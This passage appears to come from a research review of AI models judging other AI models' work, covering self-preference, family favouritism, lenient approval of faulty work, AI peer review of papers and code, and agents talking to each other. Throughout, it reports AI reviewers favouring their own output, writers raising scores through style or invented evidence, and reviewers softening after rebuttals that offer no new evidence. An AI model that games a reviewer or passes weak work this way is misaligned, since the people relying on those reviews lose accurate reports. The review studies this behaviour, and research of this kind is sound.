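|---|---|---|
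| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Across the ten judges, the "own" label added 0.15 points on average and the "other" label subtracted 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap came from harshness towards other models.

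Chae and colleagues argue that their first experiment counts against the idea that judges favour familiar text, because a model's selections should be familiar to it. But Wataoka and colleagues' explanation depends on predictable wording, and the selections contained none of the model's own wording, so both findings could be right.

### Does it matter what the prompt says about the author?

Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote the work had little effect on scores, while Chae and colleagues found that it reliably moved them. The two results are fairly close in size. The shift Chae and colleagues found, 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, is equivalent to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. In Khullar's experiment, differences of up to about 0.5 counted as small compared with the effect of putting a patch in the model's own turn. Chae and colleagues could detect a modest effect because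 they collected 4,800 scores to estimate the effect of the label alone.

The tasks were also very different. An insecure patch contains a definite flaw, whereas the originality of story ideas is a matter of taste, so a label has more room to affect the score. A smaller follow-up by Chae and colleagues supports this explanation. Ten models judged research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by only 0.20 on a 10-point scale. The label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility.

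Older evidence on labels is mixed too. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary with their own name on one set of news articles, but not clearly on the other. Probably, labels have a modest effect that depends on the task, while a model's own earlier turn can have a larger one. No single experiment has compared the two effects on the same task with the same models.

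Khullar's result is fairly reassuring for a pipeline of separate instances. A reviewer that receives the draft in a user message fits the fresh-context arrangement, even if it shares the writer's weights. The reviewer in Microsoft's sample loop receives the code this way. Self-refinement in a single context is much closer to the arrangements that produced the bias.

Chae's result predicts that a reviewer will score a draft more harshly if the prompt says another model wrote it, and more generously if the prompt says the reviewer wrote it. The harsher scoring would be the opposite of mutual flattery, but it may not be less accurate. The story selections had no correct score, and a reviewer that is usually too lenient might score more accurately when told that another model wrote the draft.

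Neither study covers drafts that the reviewer has already helped revise. By the third round of a loop, much of the text may follow the reviewer's suggestions, and the reviewer might start to rate the draft as if it were partly its own work.

### Favouritism towards related models

A company may use a large model to review the work of a smaller one from the same family (related models from one developer). *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) looked for favouritism within families by comparing nine models' scores with human scores on more than 5,000 replies. GPT and Claude judges overrated other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small because nearly every reply got a high score, but they were comparable to the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

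Without an independent measure of quality, a model's favouritism towards its own family is as hard to identify as self-preference. *League of LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI models gave an average of 79.9 points to answers from their own family and 70.9 to others, but notes that OpenAI's answers may have been better.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by asking, for example, whether a Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers more than other judges do, rather than whether it prefers them to other answers. Any real advantage in quality then applies to all judges equally. They tested four families of open models from 2024, and no model judged its own work. The table gives the share of comparisons that each family won, with ties counting as half.

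| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased towards their own families, but the simpler comparison would have made Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair. On average, the Qwen judge gave its own family 16 points more than it gave the others, and the Yi judge gave its own family slightly less. These gaps differed because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

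Predictable text again seems to explain part of the favouritism. Judges gave each token, or piece of a word, about twice the probability on average in answers from their own family. Allowing for this reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues do not claim that this proves the cause. The judges were also unreliable, since swapping the order of the two answers changed which one won in 55% of cases.

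Newer judges may be fairer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to score models' descriptions of how parts of a neural network work. GPT-5.4 gave its own descriptions 0.48 out of 1, while Gemini gave them 0.58. Gemini scored its own family's descriptions 0.07 higher than GPT-5.4 did, but it also scored Claude's 0.09 higher, so it seems to be more lenient in general. On a second measure, each judge rated its own family about 0.05 higher than the other judge did, but this didn't change the ranking. Any favouritism here was small, but two judges on one task are not enough to establish that newer judges are fairer.

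### Passing bad work more often than failing good work

A reviewer can be lenient without favouring anyone. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. The models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 92% of it valid.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but it also rejected more valid feedback than any other judge. A majority vote among all 14 judges caught only 19.2%, so adding judges did not help when they all tended to approve.

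High overall accuracy can hide this problem. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time on this set, while one that approved everything would be right 92% of the time.

*Judging the Judges* (2024) describes leniency with a simple model in which a judge applies the criteria correctly with some probability and otherwise guesses, usually choosing "correct". Under this model, a judge with the error rates above behaves as if it properly assesses about 21% of the feedback and approves about 95% of the rest.

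Uneven error rates inflate scores most when the work is poor. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the arithmetic. If θ is the share of work that is good, q₁ is the share of good work the judge passes and q₀ is the share of bad work it catches, then

expected share passed = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The table applies this formula to a judge with q₁ = 96% and q₀ = 25%.

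| Work that is good | Work the judge passes | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.5% | 35.5 points |
| 70% | 89.7% | 19.7 points |
| 90% | 93.9% | 3.9 points |
| 100% | 96.0% | −4.0 points |

This judge will overstate the quality of the work unless about 95% of it is good. In a loop that runs until the reviewer approves, a bad draft would pass in the first round 75% of the time.

The table also shows how inflation can grow without the reviewer becoming more generous. If a loop made its drafts worse, so that the share of good ones fell from 90% to 70%, inflation would rise from about 4 points to 20 even if the reviewer's error rates stayed the same. To tell whether a reviewer's standards have slipped, we need to measure how often it passes bad work in each round, as well as its average score.

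Jain's error rates come from one task and from models released by mid-2025, so they may not apply to newer reviewers. GPT-5 separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly in Khullar's fresh-context test. But a high AUROC shows only that a judge ranks good work above bad. A reviewer that gives working patches 9 and broken ones 8 has a perfect AUROC, but will approve every broken patch if the pass mark is 7.

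## AI reviewers of AI-written papers and code

Most judges in the scoring experiments saw a short piece of work only once. Researchers have also had AI reviewers assess whole scientific papers, often over several revisions, and have collected the reviews that AI tools leave on public code. In these studies, the writer and reviewer are usually separate instances, as in most review pipelines, and the work is long enough to contain faults that a reviewer could miss.

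### Pleasing a reviewer or softening one

A reviewer's scores can rise for two reasons even when the work hasn't improved. The writer may learn to add things the reviewer tends to reward, perhaps a confident summary. Or the reviewer may become more lenient during the exchange and score work higher than it would have before.

The comparison with a fresh reviewer described earlier can separate the reviewer's softening from the effect of revisions, and an independent measure shows how much the draft really improved. Suppose a reviewer that remembers the exchange gives the first draft 5 and the third draft 8, while a fresh copy gives them 5 and 7. Softening then accounts for one point of the three-point rise. If human experts rate the third draft only one point higher than the first, one of the remaining two points is real improvement and the other comes from revisions that raise the reviewer's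 score without making the draft better.

### A simulated conference

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a full cycle of writing, review and revision. The revised version of the study uses reviewers from 2026. The researchers began with 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. An AI writer received each paper's keywords and produced its own paper on the same topic. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the text. The AI writer predicted its results because real experiments would have cost too much. The researchers capped each claimed improvement at the size of the improvement in the matching human paper.

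Three reviewers then scored each paper from 1 to 10, a simulated author replied, and the reviewers reconsidered. Another instance acted as area chair (the person who weighs the reviews at a conference) and gave its own score. One model played all these roles. The simulation accepted papers with an average score of at least 6.

| Reviewer | Human papers | Model papers | Gap | Human papers accepted | Model papers accepted |
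|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 0.33 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 0.17 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 0.14 | 47% | 71% |

All three reviewers scored the model-written papers higher. The score gaps are small, but the acceptance rates differ much more because many papers were close to the threshold. Self-preference probably isn't the main cause, because only the DeepSeek reviewer came from the writer's family, and its gap was about half of GPT-5.5's. Style may matter more. When a model reworded 40% of the text of human papers while keeping their reported results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

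To see whether people agreed, the researchers took the 15 pairs in which the reviewers had most favoured the model's paper, by about 0.8 points on average. Two annotators compared each pair without knowing who had written the papers, drawn from a group of 13 with graduate-level training in computer science. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the model's in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

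With two judgments on each of 15 pairs, those percentages come to 17 votes for the human papers, 10 for the model's and 3 ties. If the annotators had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time. These were also the pairs where the AI reviewers were most likely to have wrongly favoured the model's paper. The check therefore shows that people didn't share the AI reviewers' strongest preferences for model-written work, but not that people generally prefer the human papers.

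### What happened in later rounds

Papers that scored below 6 went back for revision, with the AI reviews as guidance, for up to six rounds in all. After the first revision, average scores rose by 0.26 to 0.30 points for human papers and by 0.27 to 0.43 for model-written ones, depending on the reviewer. Some of this rise would probably have happened without any changes, because the papers were selected for their low first scores, and scores that are low partly by chance tend to be higher the next time.

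The researchers also checked whether the revisions had dealt with the reviewers' complaints. For 22 papers, they listed the issues that reviewers had raised about the original but not the revision. They set aside 56 issues that rewording could not fix, such as a request for a new experiment. The revisions had addressed 81 of the other 174, or 46.55%.

Li and colleagues see this as consistent with the higher scores, and it suggests that some of the improvement was real. But 93 complaints also disappeared although nobody had dealt with them. The reviewers might raise different issues each time. Whatever the reason, a pipeline that treats a missing complaint as a solved problem would often be wrong.

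Some human-written papers still had low scores after the sixth round. Most of them exposed failures or risks in AI systems, and ICLR's human reviewers had given them average scores between 4.5 and 6.5. Over five revisions, GPT-5.5's average for such papers fell from 5.00 to 4.75 and DeepSeek's from 5.60 to 5.15. Gemini's rose from 5.70 to 6.10 by the fourth revision, then fell to 5.75. The researchers noticed these papers because they kept failing, so they are not typical, but they show that repeated revision doesn't always raise the score.

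The papers' subject may be the reason. In a separate comparison, the AI reviewers scored papers about limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods that had the same human score. A writer that wanted higher scores from these reviewers would therefore have a reason to avoid writing about limitations.

### Ten rounds of edits

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran a longer loop on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language technology. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and then edited it in response, repeating this cycle ten times. The reviewer saw only the current version, so earlier exchanges could not make its reviews more lenient.

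The researchers tried three sets of instructions. The strictest allowed only surface changes, and the loosest allowed anything that might help, including made-up evidence. As a control, the model also reviewed the unedited papers ten times. The table compares each paper's first and final scores.

| Instructions to the editor | Score fell | Stayed the same | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28% | 45% | 27% |
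| Default | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Surface changes only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Anything allowed | 28% | 36% | 36% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after surface changes, but they also rose for 27% in the control, where nothing had changed. A better measure is the share that rose minus the share that fell, which was about 14 percentage points for surface changes and −1 for no edits. The average gain from surface changes was only a fifth of a standard deviation. It was larger for papers that the conference had rejected, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

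Letting the editor invent evidence raised as many scores as surface changes did, but it also lowered more scores. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the new material may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing much.

Since the reviewer had no memory, the edited text must have caused the gain. The study doesn't show whether the papers got better, because no person or other model scored the edited versions. The editor often reorganised the text, which may have helped human readers as well.

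Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. AI rewriting of 60 ICLR papers raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. Most of the changes were to style, and the more substantial ones often added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The rewriting seems to have pleased the reviewers without improving the papers, although the researchers inferred the lack of improvement from the edits and did not collect new human scores. Hatzel and colleagues' default instructions, a more restrained version of the same idea, produced no significant gain by those researchers' strict standard. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on the instructions and the models.

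### Other revision loops

Several systems that write research or professional documents also record a reviewer's scores from draft to draft. In *HLER* (2026), a set of agents that writes economics papers, the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 5.9 after one revision, and the final drafts averaged 6.3. Over the 12 runs, clarity rose by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. If the reviewer had only become more lenient, we might expect novelty to have risen more. The writer may have explained the same idea better, though it could also have learned what the reviewer scores as clear.

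In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), an agent revised patent applications for nine inventions over several rounds, with either the judge's feedback or, as a control, only a general instruction to improve the draft. With feedback, the judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71. Without it, the score still rose to 6.33, a gain about 70% as large. Responding to the judge's comments therefore added at most 0.38 points, which could reflect useful corrections or the judge's taste. The study also collected scores from patent attorneys, and warns against treating a rise in the judge's score as an equal improvement in professional quality.

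*MaRGen* (2025) describes a system for writing market research, whose reports reached a perfect 10 for clarity and layout within four rounds. The researchers were concerned that the reviewer might give later versions higher scores just because they were revisions, so they compared versions of the same report from different rounds in pairs and also looked over the reports themselves. They found the later versions clearly better, but they had built the system and inspected the reports only briefly.

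Two studies score the work with other models in addition to the reviewer that guides the writer. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI scientist revised 30 papers over five rounds and could run new experiments as well as edit the text. The guiding reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for each paper's best revision, and the number of papers scoring at least 6 rose from 12 to 30. Picking the best-scored revision inflates the second average, as explained earlier for loops that keep the highest score. But the system improved less without the reviewer's feedback, so the feedback contributed to the scores. A second AI reviewer, developed at Stanford, scored the original and revised papers independently.

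*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) pairs writers with graders for three rounds, and has six other graders score the first and last versions. Most of the improvement followed the first round of feedback, which raised the average score by 13 percentage points. Part of the rise came from rules that give a project 0 overall for a serious fault, so correcting one such fault could raise its score a lot. Chance also affected the scores, as three runs of the same writer and grader still differed by 21 points on average at the end, mostly because of a few pairs with very large differences.

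Other models are good graders for detecting softening because they haven't taken part in the exchange. They are less good at detecting that a writer has learned the reviewer's preferences, because AI reviewers have similar preferences. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between different AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. If a rewrite raises one AI reviewer's score, it may well raise the next one's too, and the two increases will look like independent confirmation.

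### When the author argues back

Rebuttals are the best test of whether a reviewer softens, because the author can reply to a review without changing the paper. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), an AI reviewer raised its score for 81% of papers after a confident rebuttal that offered no new evidence, and lowered its score for none. Chance variation would have lowered some scores, as it did when Hatzel and colleagues' reviewer rescored unchanged papers, so the reviewer's standard must have shifted during the exchange.

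This is probably the closest any of these studies comes to the worry about mutual praise. It shows that an AI reviewer can soften, but it covers only one exchange, so it can't show whether the reviewer softens further with every round. *ReviewerToo* (2025) also found that AI reviewers performed worse after rebuttals, and suggests that they may defer too much to the author.

Human reviewers seem harder to sway this way. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) analysed reviews from 2024 and 2025 and found that vague or defensive rebuttals had little effect on scores, while precise answers backed by evidence were most strongly associated with higher scores. Human reviewers do respond to each other, though. The scores a paper received from its other reviewers were among the best predictors of whether a reviewer would change their own.

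The simulated conference in *LLM-REVal* included rebuttals, so its reviewers could have softened their judgments in response. But every paper went through the same process in every round, so softening is a poor explanation for the rise between rounds.

### Which reviewers are generous?

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three AI reviewers, given the same instructions, scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 then went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews.

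| Reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The average correlation between pairs of AI reviewers was 0.48, so they agreed moderately about which papers were better. They disagreed much more about how good the papers were. If the pass mark were 4, a typical paper would pass with Gemini and fail badly with GPT-5. The organisers had tuned the instructions to match human scores on older ICLR papers, but Gemini's scores still weren't similar to those of the human experts.

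The distances in the table don't show whether a reviewer was too kind or too harsh, but Gemini's high average suggests that it was mostly too kind. The organisers give the example of a paper that Gemini called "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful", while the human expert suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the paper reported only the positive results. The distances may also exaggerate Gemini's usual error, because the human experts saw only papers that the AI reviewers had scored highly.

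GPT models had helped to write 62.5% of the accepted papers, but GPT-5 was the harshest reviewer. This crude comparison shows no sign of favouritism towards related models.

Models also differ when they review human-written papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. Llama-3.3-70B's scores were 1.5 to 2.4 points too high on a 10-point scale, and GPT-5.4's were about half a point too low on the ICLR papers. But Baumann and colleagues found that GPT reviewers gave ICLR 2026 papers an average of 7.3, while people gave them 4.3. The studies used different instructions, models and papers, so we can't call a family of models generous or harsh in general.

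### Do AI reviews favour AI-written papers?

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for favouritism in more than 125,000 real pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences. They estimated from word use whether a model had helped with each text. At ICLR, reviews written with a model's help scored human papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. At first sight, the larger gap suggests that model-assisted reviews favour model-assisted papers.

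The gap mostly disappeared when reviews of the same paper were compared. AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.24 points higher than human reviews for human papers and 0.34 points higher for model-assisted ones, and the difference between the two increases was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). The better explanation is that AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to weak papers, whoever wrote them, and that model-assisted papers were more often weak. For the papers that other reviewers rated worst, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones. For good papers there was hardly any difference.

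The researchers also had GPT-4o write reviews on its own, and it gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7. People who used a model to help with their reviews still distinguished between good and bad papers, so they may have adjusted its scores or used it mainly to write up their own opinions.

However, GPT-4o was strict when it acted as an area chair. It read the existing reviews of 230 papers and recommended accepting 44, while the real area chairs had accepted 107. The same model can therefore be lenient or strict depending on its role.

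### What AI reviewers miss

A reviewer may also give high scores because it misses faults. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested this by planting 1,164 contradictions in copies of published papers. Their best system, based on Claude Sonnet 4, read each paper three times before writing a review. Given four attempts, it found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. It found fewer of the contradictions that affected only minor points.

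It did much worse with real errors. In papers withdrawn by their authors because of a mistake, it identified the exact problem 16% of the time, or 26% if similar complaints are counted. The withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, which the system was not designed to review, and much stronger models have come out since.

### AI reviews of AI-written code

Public code shows AI tools reviewing each other's work outside experiments. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which its maintainers can merge or reject. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI coding agents between January 2024 and April 2026. An AI tool reviewed at least 248,641 of them, or 8.8%, and in most of these cases the same product had written and reviewed the code. Pull requests written and reviewed by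 the same product rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third.

If products reviewed their own code more leniently, they might leave fewer comments on it. The table shows the average number of comments per pull request.

| Reviewer | On its own product's code | On another AI product's code |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
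| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Three of the four products commented more on their own code, and Codex showed almost no difference. This is mild evidence that products don't review their own code more leniently. But most of the gap came from a few pull requests with very many comments, and the two groups may differ in size, programming language and type of project. A reviewer can also leave many comments and still approve the code. And two products may run on the same model, so we can't tell from the comparison whether models favour their own code.

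Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not check whether the comments were correct or what the reviewers had missed. Other evidence concerns people's decisions more than AI reviewers'. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding that maintainers of popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same projects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also discuss earlier work which found that developers adopt AI reviewers' suggestions far less often than people's. This could mean that AI reviewers raise too many trivial or mistaken points, which is a different problem from being too kind.

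All these comparisons call for some caution. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies of AIDev, a widely used dataset of agents' pull requests, reach opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort depending on which agents and projects they include. It also cites a finding that reviews of agents' code focus more on style than on deeper problems. An agent could then satisfy its reviewer by tidying the code while a serious bug remains.

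Often no person leaves a comment that might catch such a bug. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agents' pull requests in popular projects had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. Agents were the only reviewers of about 59% of the pull requests that had a review. Maintainers may still have read the code without commenting.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for the consequences of lenient review at one company. If reviewers were letting more faulty AI-written code through, the people who submitted it should have had more bugs to fix soon afterwards. Within a week of an AI-written change, they were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests they were just busier. After adjustment, the difference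 between the two effects was only 0.3 points and not statistically significant. The researchers could not link a fix to the change that had caused the bug, so they call the result suggestive.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a more direct test, which is to plant known bugs in realistic pull requests, as Teo and colleagues planted contradictions in papers. The reviewers would use the writer's own model, a related model or an unrelated one. Comparing how many bugs each reviewer catches would show whether a different model catches bugs that the writer's own model misses.

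## Agents left to talk: test conversations and an AI-run shop

Researchers have also let models talk to each other without a paper, code or other work to review, and Anthropic put two agents in charge of a small shop. The transcripts include some of the clearest examples of models praising each other more and more effusively. Few transcripts come with an independent measure of quality, so they are better evidence about praise than about leniency.

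### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic reported the best-known of these tests in May 2025 in its system card for Claude 4. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model before release. Researchers connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and gave them an open-ended instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". They analysed the words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

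In at least 90% of conversations, the instances quickly began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They were warm and enthusiastic from the start. Later, they moved from philosophy to "profuse mutual gratitude" and spiritual or poetic writing. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages that were mostly blank space. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, an Anthropic researcher who ran such experiments recalled that basically all the conversations went through "spirals of gratitude" on the way to this state. Anthropic calls it the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a kind of conversation that a model drifts into from many starting points.

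One transcript opens with a suggestion that the two instances compare their experiences as AI models. Midway through, one writes that the other's description of their dialogue "brings tears to metaphorical eyes", and the other replies that these words bring their journey to "a perfect culmination". Near the end, they exchange "Namaste" and descriptions of silence. The instances praise each other's messages, though they have produced nothing but the conversation.

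The word "perfect" appeared in every transcript, 45 times on average, and "love" appeared in 95% of them. These figures cover whole conversations, so they show how effusive the instances were but not how quickly the praise grew. Some of the averages depend on a few extreme cases. One conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji, about 90% of its uses across all 200 conversations.

When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually thanked each other profusely but had rarely reached the spiritual stage, which seems to have needed many more turns than a typical review pipeline runs for.

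Opus 4 sometimes drifted even when it had a task. In automated safety tests that gave it a task or role, it entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one test, an auditor tried to get Opus 4 to pursue rewards in dangerous ways. Opus 4 started by planning a criminal network with cryptocurrency laundering and ended by writing single Chinese characters and Buddhist sayings. Many of these scenarios were deliberately unusual, so we can't use the 13% to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary office work.

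Anthropic also showed Opus 4 some of the transcripts and asked what it made of them. It consistently expressed wonder and concluded that such conversations should continue. Opus 4 was favourably reviewing work by copies of itself, but without an independent score we can't say whether it was too favourable.

### Later generations of Claude

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, compares several generations of models. Each model was told it could act freely, then had 200 conversations with itself, again of 30 turns each. Because the setup was the same for every model, this comparison is more reliable than comparing the new figures with those from 2025.

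The topics changed first. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 most often discussed how much of the exchange was a performance (46%), while Mythos Preview most often discussed its uncertainty about its own experience (50%).

The way conversations ended also changed. Claude Opus 4.1 ended 32% of its conversations in the bliss state, which Anthropic describes here as long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. This ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Sonnet 4.6 ended 66% of its conversations by sending single emoji back and forth, and Opus 4.6 ended 57% that way. Mythos Preview ended 55% of its conversations in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation,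 Opus 4.5 used 0.2 and Mythos Preview used 37.

Newer models can still be effusive. In one transcript, two copies of Mythos Preview discuss whether their uncertainty is genuine, write a sonnet together and then try to say goodbye. One promises to let the other have the last word, and the other calls this "a real gift". Earlier, though, one had called a sentence in the other's first message suspiciously smooth. Anthropic does not report how often models express gratitude or criticism in these conversations, so it's hard to say how much mutual praise remains.

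Mythos Preview also escalated when its partner gave it no praise. In a separate test, a user repeatedly sent only "hi". After about seven confused replies, the model typically began a story or a newsletter and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. One version had a cast of 11 animals and a villain called Lord Bye-ron. Mutual praise between agents may therefore be one case of a broader tendency for a model to keep building on what it has already written.

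The model's role probably also matters. Anthropic staff sometimes found Mythos Preview "disrespectful" towards subagents, the instances it assigns parts of a task to. It gave them curt orders and explained trivial things at length while leaving out necessary context. A model that thanks an equal may still be brusque with a subordinate, just as GPT-4o was generous when reviewing conference papers but strict when acting as area chair.

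The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has no entry for conversations of this kind.

### Has the bliss state really gone?

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found the bliss state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the generation where Anthropic reported that it vanished. They ran five conversations between two instances of each of seven models, with 30 messages from each instance per conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also acted as judge and assigned each stretch of conversation to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached these two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

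The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. One of the bliss phases is "symbolic compression", which could include the exchanges of single emoji that Anthropic counted as a separate ending. The instructions also differed, five conversations per model is a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 was judging conversations between its own copies. Human readers could check whether the findings conflict by applying one definition to both sets of transcripts. Until then, it seems safer to conclude that the most extravagant form has become rarer in Claude, not that newer models have stopped drifting.

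Lopez-Sola and colleagues also left each finished conversation in the context and asked the model 300 questions that invited dangerous answers, mostly about scientific topics such as chemistry. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek gave safe responses much more often than they did without the conversation. Grok improved more modestly, GPT-4.1 nano barely improved, and Claude had almost no room to improve. If long, friendly conversations made models more compliant in general, we'd expect more dangerous answers.

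The spiritual content may have contributed little to the models' increased safety, since a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer. The models also didn't simply refuse everything. Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more harmless questions than before, though Grok refused about six times as many. These results are mildly reassuring, but rejecting a weak draft is very different from refusing to explain a dangerous reaction.

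### A manager for the shopkeeper

Anthropic's shop provides a better test of whether one agent can discipline another, because the agents had money to lose. In the first phase, an AI shopkeeper, Claudius, a modified Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. The shop lost money, partly because Claudius gave too many discounts and free items.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the second phase, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents can run businesses. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and got better tools for tracking stock, customers and prices. It also got an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a shared Slack channel. Claudius proposed favours for customers and Cash approved or refused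 them, so the two agents formed a review pipeline for business decisions.

Cash sounded strict at first. In one message, it announced that it had to approve every financial decision and that no price could leave a margin below 50%. In the same message, it praised Claudius for "excellent execution" after a day of $408.75 in revenue, about twice the target. It also misstated the gap to the quarter's target as $12,287.25, when the figures beside it give $12,350.80.

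| Measure | After Cash's arrival |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | Fell by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Requests for lenient treatment of customers | More than 100 refused, about eight times as many approved |

Cash therefore approved about 89% of the requests. That suggests leniency in an agent whose job was to protect profits, but doesn't prove it, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. Nobody has published an independent assessment of which ones deserved approval. The figures are also totals for the whole period, so they don't show whether Cash became more lenient over time.

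The rise in refunds and credits is more troubling because, as Anthropic notes, both meant giving up the revenue entirely, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Cash seems to have made the shop less generous with discounts but more generous with refunds and credits. But the totals may have risen partly because the shop was selling more and had opened branches in New York and London.

We also can't work out whether customers received more or less overall, because Anthropic gives the changes in discounts and refunds but not the starting amounts. Suppose the shop had been giving $100 a week in discounts and $30 in refunds. Cutting discounts by 80% would save $80 and tripling refunds would cost $60, so the shop would gain. If refunds had started at $50, tripling them would cost $100, and the shop would be worse off.

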